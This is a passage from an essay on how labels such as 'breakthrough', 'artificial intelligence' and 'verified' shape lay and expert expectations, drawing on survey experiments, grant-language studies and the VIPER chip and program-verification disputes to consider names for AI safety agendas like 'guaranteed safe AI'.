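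In the control group, 11% rated the drug "very" or "completely" effective. Adding either word raised this to about a quarter, and raised the share who thought the supporting evidence was strong from 43% to around 60%. The facts about the drug were the same in every group, so this is close to a pure label effect. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 120 people, and the increase of about 13 points in the share rating the drug effective has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. The sample size is also uncertain, because *FDA "Breakthrough Drugs"*, the trial's entry in a public registry, lists 458 participants rather than about 600.

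The researchers then asked people to choose between a "breakthrough" drug and one that met the breakthrough criteria, for a potentially deadly condition. Ninety-two per cent chose the "breakthrough" drug. *What Do Doctors Know About FDA Drug Approval Standards* (Deak, 2016) discusses a survey in which 94% of physicians did much the same. Such choices are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups. When two options differ in one word, people have only that word to choose by, and they can reasonably suspect that whoever wrote the question meant something by it.

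People who read the explanations were less likely to believe, wrongly, that the drug had been proved to save lives.

Words that express caution seem to have less influence than words of praise. *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, an online randomised trial, varied how a research summary described a drug's benefit. One version presented the effect as having been shown, another presented only an indication of an effect, and a third added that more research was needed. The trial found no statistically significant difference in how effective readers thought the drug was (P = .25). Varying the kind of uncertainty made no significant difference either (P = .73).

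When the summary gave three sources of uncertainty instead of two, the share of readers who thought the drug possibly beneficial fell from 56% to 47%. The P value was .04 and the trial made several other comparisons, so this result could easily be a fluke. The two null results don't prove that hedging never works, and the trial used a different drug summary and different readers from the "breakthrough" study. Still, they suggest that adding a cautious word may not fix a name, because many readers may not notice the difference between "shown" and "indicated" that a statistician considers large.

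### "Algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence"

The experiments closest to AI safety concern what to call software that makes decisions about people. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two of them, with native English speakers recruited online, mostly in Britain.

In the first experiment, each of 397 people saw one of ten terms and rated what it referred to, with no further information. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average competence rating was 4.10 for "computer program", 4.01 for "artificial intelligence", 3.74 for "algorithm" and 3.44 for "sophisticated statistical model", the lowest of the ten. The choice of term accounted for 18% of the variation in competence ratings and 44% of the variation in familiarity.

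These differences are big, but they aren't quite label effects, because the labels described different things. Someone who rates "computers" as more familiar than "statistical models" is correctly reporting that they have encountered more computers.

The same participants also judged whether the system they had in mind would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no detectable difference. On a five-point scale, the estimates for the nine other terms were all within 0.14 points of the estimate for "artificial intelligence", each with a margin of error of about 0.27, so the study rules out a large effect. Ratings differed between tasks by as much as 1.8 points. Langer and colleagues suggest that an explicit comparison with humans made people group all the terms together as "not a human".

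The second experiment did hold the system constant and changed only what it was called. Each of 622 people read one of two short stories. In one, a system at a call centre judges employees by the content and tone of their calls. In the other, a system in a factory uses data on worn-out parts to assign maintenance checks. For comparison, some versions made a human manager the decision-maker. Participants rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7.

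| Name of the decision-maker | Trust: judging call-centre staff | Trust: assigning maintenance checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

At the call centre, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more than an "artificial intelligence" that did the same job. The difference is about one standard deviation, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. People also trusted an "algorithm" more than an "artificial intelligence", by about half as much, and the small advantage of "computer program" was not statistically significant. Ratings of fairness followed a similar pattern, but the name had no significant effect on a seven-question measure of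 whether the procedure was just.

"Sophisticated statistical model", the most trusted software at the call centre, was the least trusted in the factory. The same name can evidently make a system sound better for one purpose and worse for another, which makes it hard to compile a list of safe words. The job affected trust more than the name did. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was about two and a half points higher when it assigned maintenance checks than when it judged staff.

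The details warrant caution because each cell of the table is based on 40 to 48 people, who spent about four minutes on the study. The study also always paired "statistical model" with "sophisticated", a word of praise that may have affected the responses.

Langer and colleagues also argue that terminology can decide whether a study replicates. Lee's earlier experiment used the word "algorithm" and found no significant difference between trust in algorithms and trust in managers for assigning work. The new study found a significant difference for "algorithm" and three other terms, but not for "computer program" or "robot". This argument is less convincing than the rest of the paper because the two studies got different results with the same word, so something else must differ between them.

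For AI safety, the most useful finding may be that people gave "artificial intelligence" a high rating for competence but the lowest rating for trust when it judged staff. A name can raise one expectation without raising others. "Guaranteed safe AI" might lead some readers to expect more from the research and others to suspect a sales pitch, and an experiment with only one question about the name could miss one of these reactions.

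### Climate change and road crashes

Most people had heard of climate change, and many had taken a side on it, long before researchers tested the effects of changing its name. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) asked 2,267 American adults whether the phenomenon was real. Among Republicans, 44.0% said yes when the question used "global warming" and 60.2% when it used "climate change". Among Democrats, the figures were nearly the same, at 86.9% and 86.4%.

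The two questions behind the Republican result, a famous example of a label effect, differed in more than the label. The "global warming" version asked about the world's temperature going up, and the other about it changing. Someone who thinks temperatures fluctuate without trending upward could honestly answer no to the first and yes to the second. Some of the 16-point gap may therefore come from this difference in meaning, and the study doesn't show how much.

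In *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned more than 5,000 Americans to questions that used one of five terms. "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency", which campaigners and some newspapers had adopted in the hope of conveying urgency, did not make people more concerned than the familiar "climate change" and "global warming" did. "Climate justice", which fewer people knew, produced less concern. The stronger terms seem to have added very little for readers who already knew what the words referred to.

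Wording also affected how people judged a road crash, an even more familiar subject than climate change. In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019) gave 999 people one of three versions of a news report about a driver who hit a pedestrian. The sentences in one version focused on the pedestrian, those in another focused on the driver, and a third version put the crash in the context of others. Readers of the pedestrian-focused version were more inclined to blame the pedestrian, while those given the wider context were more inclined to favour changes to the road.

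The reports differed in sentence structure and content, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of a single word such as "accident", which road safety campaigners have urged journalists to drop. It does suggest why familiarity with a subject protects people from the influence of wording in some cases and not in others. The participants were familiar with traffic, but all they knew about this crash came from the report.

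### When a name has a large effect

A simple model accounts for much of this. Suppose that a reader's expectation is a weighted average of what the name suggests and what the reader knows from other sources:

expectation = w × (what the name suggests) + (1 − w) × (what else the reader knows)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and shrinks as the reader gets more information that they can use. If two names are attached to the same thing, the second term is the same for both, and subtracting one expectation from the other leaves:

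label effect = w × (difference between what the two names suggest)

Changing a label can have little effect, either because readers have plenty of other information or because the two names suggest much the same thing.

To apply this to an agenda with invented figures, suppose the name "guaranteed safe AI" alone suggests a 90% chance that the systems will be harmless, and "conditional safety bounds for AI" suggests 50%. Someone who sees only a headline might give the name a weight (w) of 0.8, so the choice of name would change their expectation by 32 percentage points. The change would be only 8 points for someone who has read and understood a summary and has a w of perhaps 0.2.

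The IIHS survey is near one end of this range, since its respondents had only the name. The comparison of "climate crisis" with "climate change" is near the other, because people already knew the subject and both names brought it to mind. The "breakthrough" trial is harder to place, because its participants had a factual description of the drug and the word still doubled the share who thought it very effective. Most of them probably couldn't tell what the facts implied, and information reduces the influence of a name only if readers can use it. A shrinking tumour sounds like good news, but it takes some training to know how often patients with shrinking tumours go on to live longer.

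The name of an AI safety agenda matters because the facts that accompany it are hard to interpret. For example, the sentence "the proof bounds the probability of violating the specification, given the world model" is accurate, but a newcomer may learn almost nothing from it and rely on the word "guaranteed" instead.

Langer and colleagues found that responses varied more between names at the call centre, where people disliked the idea of software making the decision. They tentatively suggest that people who are surprised or uneasy scrutinise whatever information they have. Their explanation seems to conflict with this model, since it implies that paying more attention makes the name matter more. The conflict mostly disappears because participants had only a few sentences to scrutinise, and these left out how well the system worked, so closer reading would lead them back to its name. The researchers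 expect that details such as a tested accuracy of 95% would weaken the effect, though they didn't test this.

Most people have never heard of "guaranteed safe AI" or "provably safe AI", and few have a settled opinion about either. If they respond to these names as people did to the names of cars and drugs, the names could change their expectations by ten percentage points or more, especially when they come across them in a headline or a minister's speech. This extrapolates from products people think about buying and using to research programmes they mostly don't think about at all. Once an agenda is politically contested, changing its name may have as little effect as changing "climate change" to "climate crisis".

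In the trial of hedged summaries, replacing a confident word with a cautious one had no clear effect, but in the "breakthrough" trial, a plain statement that approval was conditional corrected a specific false belief. Researchers may therefore help lay readers less by adding "conditional" to an agenda's name than by stating beside the name, in familiar words, what they have not proved.

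## How wording affects expert readers and grant decisions

The people who decide which AI safety research to fund are mostly reviewers, programme managers and officials, many with scientific training or long experience of reading proposals. If a name has less influence on readers who have more information they can use, these readers should be hard to sway. Some of the best tests come from medicine, where researchers have studied how doctors interpret the research claims they read as part of their work.

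### Cancer specialists and favourable spin

In medical research, "spin" is reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. Boutron and colleagues tested its effect on experts in a randomised trial, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They took published abstracts that had favourable conclusions even though the cancer trials they described had found no statistically significant benefit on the main outcome, and rewrote them without the spin. They then gave 150 clinicians an original abstract and another 150 a rewritten one. All 300 had written trial reports, worked as trial investigators or reviewed French national grants.

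Clinicians who read the spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). Judging by the width of that interval, this is a small difference, about a quarter of a standard deviation. These clinicians were also more interested in reading the full article, but rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous. The two groups' ratings of the study's importance did not differ detectably.

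On average, readers of the spun abstracts thought less of the study but more of the treatment. Some readers may have noticed that the conclusion went beyond the results and still been swayed by it, or the suspicious readers and the swayed readers may have been different people.

The trial is better evidence about bold claims in an abstract than about bold titles. Spin changes what a conclusion says about the results, so an objection to it passes the renaming test. There is also little evidence about whether spin influences readers. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, found that only 2 of 35 reports had examined how it affects readers' interpretation.

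### What doctors take "breakthrough therapy" to mean

The FDA's "breakthrough therapy" designation, which made lay readers think better of a drug, is more like the name of an agenda. Kesselheim and colleagues surveyed doctors about how they understood it. According to Deak, they contacted 1,148 internists and specialists, chosen at random from a national list of certified doctors, and 692 replied.

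Other researchers have since put some of the same questions to health professionals. *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* (Herink, Johnston and colleagues, 2022) surveyed American pharmacists in clinical practice, and *Physician Perceptions of the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy Designation* (Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues, 2022) surveyed primary care doctors and oncologists. All three surveys included a question about what evidence the FDA requires for the breakthrough therapy designation (the correct answer is preliminary evidence) and a choice between a drug with the official label and one described in other words.

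| Respondents | Number | Knew that preliminary evidence is enough | Chose the "breakthrough" drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (published 2016) | 692 | 45% | 94% |
| Pharmacists (2019) | 226 | 67% | 89% |
| Physicians (2019–20) | 2,126 | 65% | 59% |

Learning could explain the fall from 94% to 59%, but so could a change in how the alternative drug was described. More of the later doctors knew the definition, although Paquin and colleagues asked only those who had heard of the designation. The 2016 question said that the alternative drug "has not been shown to improve survival or disease-related symptoms", which might have put off even a doctor who knew the definition perfectly. Paquin and colleagues left out that statement and said that the drug might be a substantial improvement on existing treatments.

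The pharmacists' answers help separate the two explanations. They answered the 2016 version of the question only months before Paquin and colleagues began their survey. Two thirds of them knew what evidence the label requires, and nearly nine in ten still chose the drug with the label. This suggests much of the fall among doctors came from the new wording, though fewer than one in ten of the pharmacists surveyed replied.

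The later question is the fairer test because its two options mean the same thing, so doctors who gave the label no weight should have split about evenly. Instead, 59% chose the option with the label and 41% chose the other. Some of that lead may be due to the regulator rather than the word, because only the labeled option mentioned the FDA. Researchers who name their own agenda don't have a regulator's backing.

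Familiarity with the term gave doctors little protection against its influence. More than half of the oncologists said they were familiar or very familiar with the FDA designation, compared with about one in six primary care doctors. Yet despite their expertise in cancer, the oncologists were not significantly more likely to know what evidence the designation requires, and 63% of them chose the labelled drug.

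### Counting promotional words

Funders seldom allow experiments on real decisions, so researchers who study grants mostly count words. Many of them use a list of promotional adjectives from *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022). Millar and his colleagues collected 901,717 abstracts of projects funded between 1985 and 2020 by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and found the adjectives whose frequency had changed. A linguist and a biomedical researcher then read samples of each adjective in use, and classed a use as promotional if deleting the word or replacing it with a neutral one would not change the information in the sentence.

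This left 139 adjectives, including "novel", "critical", "transformative" and "unprecedented". Of these, 130 had become more common, while a few, including "important", had become less common. The share of abstracts with at least one of the adjectives rose from 72% to 97%.

An adjective qualified for this list if more than 30% of its uses were promotional, so studies that count listed words such as "first" or "major" include many uses that aren't promotional. *Hype or not* (2025) describes an attempt to formalise the judgement of what is promotional so that software can detect it automatically. Millar and colleagues report a mean increase of 1,378%, but that is an average of the increases for each adjective, and some adjectives hardly appeared in 1985. "Sustainable" appeared once that year and rose by 25,157%. The combined frequency of the words slightly more than doubled, from about 6,000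 per million to about 13,000. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites the study for an increase of over 1,300% in promotional words per million, which overstates the growth.

Applicants may be giving funders what they ask for. The NIH tells applicants that reviewers will score "significance" and "innovation", and words about importance and novelty have increased the most.

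### Why funded grants are not enough

It is tempting to conclude from these trends that promotional language wins grants. Millar and colleagues decline to do so, because they had no unsuccessful applications to compare. Invented figures show why this matters. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and supports 200, of which 160 use bold wording. Anyone who looks only at the winners will see that 80% of them are bold. What this means depends on the 800 applications that nobody outside the funder can read:

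| Bold wording among the 800 rejected | Success rate with bold wording | Success rate with plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| 480 applications | 25% | 11% |
| 720 applications | 18% | 33% |

The funded grants are identical in both rows, but bold applicants succeed more than twice as often as plain ones in one row and little more than half as often in the other. A larger sample of funded grants would therefore not show whether bold wording helps. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) has the same limitation, because it looks for traces of AI-written text only in funded abstracts, 221,425 of them from American and British agencies.

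### Comparing winners with losers

Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied both funded and rejected applications in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*. They had 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and about 3,200 that researchers at one American university had sent to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). For each proposal, they calculated the percentage of words that were on Millar's list, which was typically about 1%. They then estimated how this percentage related to the funding decision, controlling for the applicant's age, gender, publications, citations and earlier grants, and for the proposal's length, readability, budget, year and programme area.

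At the Danish foundation, each additional percentage point of promotional words in a proposal was associated with 46% higher odds of funding. The estimated chance of funding rose from 11% for proposals with the smallest share of promotional words to 21% for those with the largest. The American proposals showed a similar pattern.

Qiu and colleagues report much the same for medical proposals, but their study is not an independent replication because the two teams and their data overlap. In their raw figures for the Danish foundation, promotional words made up 1.02% of funded proposals and 0.98% of rejected ones, a difference of about one word in an average proposal of roughly 2,800 words. A gap of a full percentage point between proposals would be two and a half standard deviations. Their estimate implies that an applicant with a 17% chance of funding at the average rate of promotional words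 would have a chance of just under 20% at a rate one standard deviation higher.

Even that modest gain may not come from the words, because better projects may invite bolder descriptions. Suppose that half of 1,000 proposals are strong and half are weak, and that reviewers ignore wording completely, funding 30% of the strong ones and 10% of the weak. If 60% of the strong applicants write boldly and 40% of the weak ones do, then:

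- bold proposals: 300 strong and 200 weak, of which 90 + 20 = 110 win, or 22%
- plain proposals: 200 strong and 300 weak, of which 60 + 30 = 90 win, or 18%

Bold wording seems to add four points, although it has no effect. The bias could also hide a real benefit from bold wording if people with weak projects oversell them.

Statistical controls remove this bias only if they capture what reviewers see as quality. An applicant's publications and past grants capture it only partly, because a good scientist can have a poor idea. Peng and colleagues also measured each proposal's novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in its references were. Proposals with more promotional words scored higher, which the team takes as a sign that the words reflect real innovation. But the novelty score did not predict funding, so this kind of novelty is unlikely to explain why proposals with more promotional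 words succeeded, though something else about the projects could.

They also found that bolder proposals led to papers in journals with higher impact factors, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited. This is not good evidence of quality, because promotion can also sway journals and readers. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* reports the finding stated in its title, and scientists who write boldly to funders probably write boldly to editors too.

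Peng and colleagues came closest to an experiment when they replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms and left the rest of each proposal unchanged. When they replaced every such word, about nine in ten of the American proposals scored lower for positive sentiment. But the scores came from a language model trained on sentences that people had rated, so the test shows that "revolutionary" sounds more positive than "different". It doesn't show that reviewers would be more likely to fund a proposal that used the more positive word. Qiu and colleagues call for experiments and for data on how panels reach their decisions.

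### Different institutions, different reactions

In patent applications, the same words can go with a lower chance of success. Zhao, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation*, studied 2.7 million granted and rejected US applications. After matching applications on novelty, the inventors' records and other characteristics, they found that the fifth with the most promotional language had a success rate 5.5 percentage points lower than the fifth with the least. Yet the more promotional applications tended to be more novel, and those that became patents received more citations. Grant reviewers judge what a project might achieve, while patent examiners compare exact claims with earlier inventions and may take enthusiasm as a sign of padding.

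The least experienced examiners were the most averse to promotional words, while the most experienced fifth responded to them favourably. Zhao and colleagues suggest that experts learn to look past the wording to the invention. An examiner who did so completely would not respond to the wording at all, so experience seems to change the reaction to promotional words rather than remove it. Like the grant studies, this one is observational, and the applications may differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

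Expert readers may rely most on wording when the merits are unclear. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, analysed 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* and their reviews. Reviewers disagreed more about the novelty of papers that used more promotional language, but only when the papers were moderately novel. That pattern fits this idea. However, all of these papers had been published, so the study omits any that such language helped get rejected.

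*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger design to study a related question. The researchers estimated the amount of AI-generated wording in confidential proposals from two American universities and compared proposals by the same investigator, which controls for lasting differences in talent or style between applicants. Moving from low to high AI involvement was associated with an increase of about four percentage points in the chance of NIH funding, but with no detectable change at the NSF.

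Qian and colleagues still call their results correlations, and one of their checks supports that caution. Proposals with more AI wording were also more similar to projects the agency had recently funded, but when the researchers had a language model rewrite old abstracts, the abstracts did not become more similar to funded work. The similarity therefore seems to come from the ideas as well as the prose. Even two proposals by the same scientist may differ in the kind of project they propose as well as in style.

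### AI grants and AI safety funders

Wang and Sun (2026), in *Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research*, compare 400 funded grant abstracts from the United States and China with papers that came out of the grants. They had Google's Gemini score each text for grand claims about national priorities and social impact, and two people checked a fifth of the pairs. AI grants scored higher than cancer grants in both countries. The American AI grants all came from the NSF and the cancer grants from the NIH, so the difference there could be due to the agencies rather than the fields. The Chinese comparison avoids this problem because a single agency funded both fields.

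The grand claims mostly disappeared in the papers, and the drop was larger in AI. Researchers would produce this pattern if they promised funders more than they would defend to other scientists. Honest researchers would produce it too, because they have to explain in a grant application why the public should pay for the work, and report in a paper what happened. The study covers only successful grants and the most cited paper from each, and it does not separate AI safety from other work on AI.

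Direct evidence about AI safety funders is scarce and anecdotal. When a funder names the programme, as ARIA did with Safeguarded AI, the name can't have persuaded the funder the way an applicant's wording might. The name could still affect who applies or what ministers expect. Better evidence would come from the reasons funders record when they choose between proposals, especially if two teams had offered similar work under different names.

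Wording affects grants most obviously when officials use it to filter applications. *GrantCheck* describes software that helps American universities screen applications for politically sensitive terms, including some related to diversity and climate change, because proposals that contain them risk delay or rejection. Similarly, an official with a budget for "AI safety" may never come across a relevant project described in other terms.

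### From an adjective to a name

Millar's list includes "safer", "robust" and "rigorous" but not "provable", "guaranteed", "verified" or "aligned". The list comes from medical abstracts, where the missing words may be rare. More importantly, a word counts as promotional if removing it leaves the information unchanged, and the missing words can add information. Without "guaranteed", the name "guaranteed safe AI" would no longer indicate that the researchers want a provable bound on failure. Findings about promotional words may therefore not apply to such words.

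Agenda names and promotional wording in proposals also differ in amount. An applicant would need 28 more promotional words to raise their share of a 2,800-word proposal by one percentage point. Repeating an agenda's name could supply that many, but readers probably stop noticing the promise in a name they have seen twenty times, as they did with the General Problem Solver.

Grant studies also miss the decision in which an agenda's name would matter most, a funder's choice between different agendas. If every applicant to a call writes "guaranteed safe AI", the phrase can't give one an advantage over another, but it could help that agenda win funding over a different one. Peng and colleagues compare proposals within programme areas, which is sensible for their purpose but excludes choices between agendas.

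The surveys about "breakthrough" therapies are a better guide, because they concern a label whose technical meaning is weaker than its ordinary one. If AI safety reviewers resemble the doctors, knowing the particular term will protect them from misreading it more than general expertise will. A machine learning researcher on a funding panel may judge experiments very well but have no more training in formal proof than an oncologist has in drug regulation. That researcher could need the same explanation of "guaranteed" as the official who has an afternoon to rank twenty proposals.

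## Past disputes over "proved" and "verified" in computing

Computing has had several disputes over strong words such as "proved" and "verified". In the late 1980s, an Australian railway company chose a British microprocessor that its sellers advertised as mathematically proved, and the company later threatened to sue. Engineers who buy chips for safety-critical equipment are trained readers, but few of them are logicians. Unlike the experiments on labels, these disputes involved real products, money and careers, but they are harder to interpret because the cases differed in more than their wording.

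### VIPER, the "verified" chip

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research station of the British Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER chip, or "Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability". RSRE intended it for uses in which a computer error could kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power plant control. The designers kept the chip simple to make it easier to reason about, and had it halt whenever it detected an error. In January 1988 a small company, Charter Technologies, obtained a licence to commercialise the work. Promotional material offered customers "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it".

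RSRE described the chip at four levels, each more detailed than the last, and planned to link them by proofs:

- The top level gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and on the registers that a programmer can see.
- The major-state level breaks each instruction into a sequence of events, such as fetching it from memory and then doing the arithmetic.
- The block model describes the processor's main units, including the one that does arithmetic, and the signals that pass between them.
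- The gate level is the circuit that the manufacturers built.

RSRE engaged Avra Cohn of Cambridge University to construct the upper proofs with software that checks every step. Cohn (1989), in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, explains how far she got. NASA, the US space agency, commissioned an outside review, which Brock and Hunt (1991) published as *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*. The two accounts agree on the state of each link:

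| Levels compared | Work done | State |
|---|---|---|
| Top level and major state | Machine-checked proof of over a million steps | Finished |
| Top level and block model | Machine-checked derivation of what the block model does | Comparison with the top level unfinished |
| Block model and gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | Not a formal proof |

The finished proof covered little that a customer would care about. It showed that events happen in the right order, but both levels used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, so Cohn never had to work out what that unit did, and the proof would still be valid if the unit added incorrectly.

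For the block model, Cohn derived the effect of every instruction but did not prove that the effects matched the top level, because resources were limited and nobody had yet built the necessary library of theorems about strings of bits. The designers read her results and found no obvious errors.

At the lowest level, RSRE used a method it called intelligent exhaustion, which skips inputs that cannot affect the result. For example, an AND gate gives 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0, so a single test covers both values of the other input. The method is as good as testing every possible input if the patterns together cover them all, but RSRE never proved that they did. The method is also impractical for arithmetic on large numbers. Testing whether an adder for n-bit numbers carries correctly takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, which is 64 for 4-bit numbers and about 17 billion for VIPER's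 32-bit numbers. RSRE therefore tested the arithmetic unit in 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering argument to show that eight slices would work together. In August 1989, well after the advertisements had appeared, RSRE repeated the low-level checks on a newer version of the chip with a better method.

Even a complete chain of proofs would have had gaps. The top level did not cover resetting the chip or halting it when the memory failed to respond, although these features mattered for safety. It also defined addition as an operation on strings of bits without specifying which strings stood for negative numbers, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a program adds −3 and 5 correctly.

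The models were also only informally connected to the chips. Manufacturers were already building the chips when Cohn began, and she found errors in the models that did not appear in the hardware. She introduced one herself by swapping the names of two lines when she turned a diagram into logic. She then derived plausible results from the faulty description and noticed the mistake only by chance.

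Cohn distinguishes two faults in the advertising. A claim to have proved something about a chip may be "just an imprecise use of words", since logic applies to descriptions and not to silicon. But other promotional material claimed a proof for the gate-level design, which she says "could be called a false claim". The renaming test also separates these faults. Readers can correct the loose wording by taking "chip" to mean "model of the chip", but the gate-level claim would have been false whatever the chip was called, because the proof did not exist. The name VIPER describes the processor only as "verifiable", which the sales literature changed to "verified".

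Brock and Hunt conclude that VIPER "has not been formally verified", though they accept that it had been verified in the traditional engineering sense, through extensive simulation and informal checks. Whether the chip was verified therefore depended on which technical sense of the word was meant. Cohn, who had worked on VIPER, reached a similar conclusion, and John Kershaw, VIPER's project leader, admitted in a foreword to the NASA report that the proof was incomplete. Without their statements, a sceptical reader might suspect rivalry, because Hunt had verified a processor of his own and the report repeatedly compares VIPER unfavourably with that processor's successor.

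### Who relied on the claim

Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, reposted an article from the trade newspaper *Computer Weekly* about VIPER's first commercial user, Teknis International Railroad Systems of Adelaide. Teknis was developing a system to control signals and railway crossings as part of an A$12 million project. It had been working with the chip for 18 months when it learned of academic reports that disputed the claims about verification. It threatened legal action for misrepresentation against both the ministry and Charter. Its business development manager said the company wanted "every comfort we can get" from the developers and suppliers.

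Charter, too, said that nobody had shown it Cohn's findings until mid-1989, about a year after RSRE received them. Marconi, which was making prototype circuits, scaled back its commitment while it waited for the ministry to discuss "what could be guaranteed for Viper".

The article does not report what Teknis's engineers thought "verified" meant when they chose the chip. The request for comfort suggests that the company saw the claim as an assurance from the seller. But its engineers may have understood formal proof and been angry only because the proof was unfinished.

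In May 1991, Tam Dalyell asked in the British Parliament whether the ministry would accept full responsibility for any damage, injury or death caused by errors in VIPER's design (Hansard, 1991). Kenneth Carlisle replied for the ministry that any such question would depend on the law. He described VIPER as the best microprocessor design available for safety-critical uses and said that nobody had found an error in it. He also said that the ministry was not using it in any of its own safety-critical systems.

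Carlisle referred to a "debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was proved. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, likewise finds a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". That description fits the lowest level well, because RSRE's reports called its simulation method a formal proof and the NASA reviewers did not accept that. It fits the block model less well, because Cohn had not finished that proof and said so.

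In his answer, Carlisle cited legal proceedings over VIPER as a reason not to comment further. According to a second Hansard answer, from June, Charter was in liquidation. Neither answer names the parties, reports a ruling or links the company's failure to the dispute. Charter may have failed because it sold too few chips, since Marconi had no commercial orders for VIPER in 1990. The case therefore shows that a claim of proof can end up in a legal dispute, but it doesn't show what a court would have required the sellers to deliver.

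### The case against program verification

VIPER's critics accepted that formal verification was possible but complained that this example was incomplete. Other computer scientists had argued for years about whether anyone could usefully verify software at all. Verifying programs is almost as old as the computer. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces it to John von Neumann and Alan Turing, who proved a small program correct in 1948.

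The best-known attack came from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, a paper that advocates of provably safe AI still cite. Its main argument has three steps:

1. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, retell it, use it and correct its mistakes.
2. Formal verifications of programs are so long and dull that nobody will read them.
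3. Verifications therefore cannot go through this social process, and cannot give anyone confidence in a program.

The history of mathematics supports the first step. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. De Millo and colleagues also argued that real programs have messy specifications that keep changing. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Because changing one line can wreck a program, they saw no reason to think a proof would survive routine maintenance.

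De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer whose computer has just displayed the message "VERIFIED". The programmer knows that the program is formally correct, but not whether it is "reliable, dependable, trustworthy, safe". They feared that such a message would lead people to remove safeguards, and cited Euclid, a programming language intended for verification. Its designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified. This supports McDermott's suspicion that specialists can be misled by their own terms, although the designers may have been relying on the method more than the word.

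In November 1979, Communications of the ACM printed letters of reply from computer scientists and programmers under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Most of the letter writers were delighted with the paper. A manager at a services company expressed thanks for the paper's explanation of why he didn't need to look for formal proofs of his programs.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport compared programmers who only run tests to geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by drawing diagrams. He wrote that a program without an argument for its correctness was like a conjecture.

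W. D. Maurer, who had taught verification for eight years, wrote the longest reply. He conceded that no proof can show whether a specification is what the users wanted. A verified program might still send a customer a cheque for $0.00 if the specification did not rule that out. He added that a proper verifier would display not just "VERIFIED" but also its assumptions about the program's input and what the program would do under those assumptions. He thought maintenance was manageable, because a programmer who changed one subroutine could keep most of the proofs about the others. He offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, but admitted that this was not cost-effective.

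Maurer's letter also bears on the charge that researchers claim more than they defend. He said the paper attacked a view of verification that had been obsolete for at least two years, but conceded that most people in the field, himself included, had held it for a long time. So the critics were attacking a claim that verification researchers had actually made, even if the more careful ones had since given it up.

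De Millo and colleagues replied that if verifiers no longer promised perfection, they needed evidence that proofs found errors at least as well as ordinary testing, and said there was none. That demand was reasonable in 1979, and Maurer's letter does not meet it.

### How the 1979 argument has fared

The second step of the argument matters much less than De Millo and colleagues thought. Nobody reads a million-step proof, but software can check one, and people can then concentrate on the specification and the checking program. Mathematicians have begun to work this way too. A commenter on the blog post *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (Bill, 2021) cites the machine-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and remarks that mathematics has become more like program verification.

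De Millo and colleagues also believed that nobody could verify a system large and flexible enough to do a real-world task. The seL4 kernel and the rebuilt quadcopter show they were wrong, at least for small systems whose specifications stay fairly stable.

Their doubts about specifications have held up much better. Bill reports Lipton's story about a program that was proved to meet its specification, but the specification turned out to be a tautology that any program would meet. Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, later conceded that software had grown far beyond what formal methods could comfortably handle, without the failures he had expected. The failures that did occur nearly always came from poor analysis of requirements or poor management. He concluded that "the world just does not suffer significantly from the kind of problem" that his research was meant to solve.

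De Millo et al.'s paper may have persuaded more people than its evidence justified. The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper*, written for students, notes that the paper relies on informal arguments from experience and one short example of a verification. Many of the students had accepted its argument uncritically.

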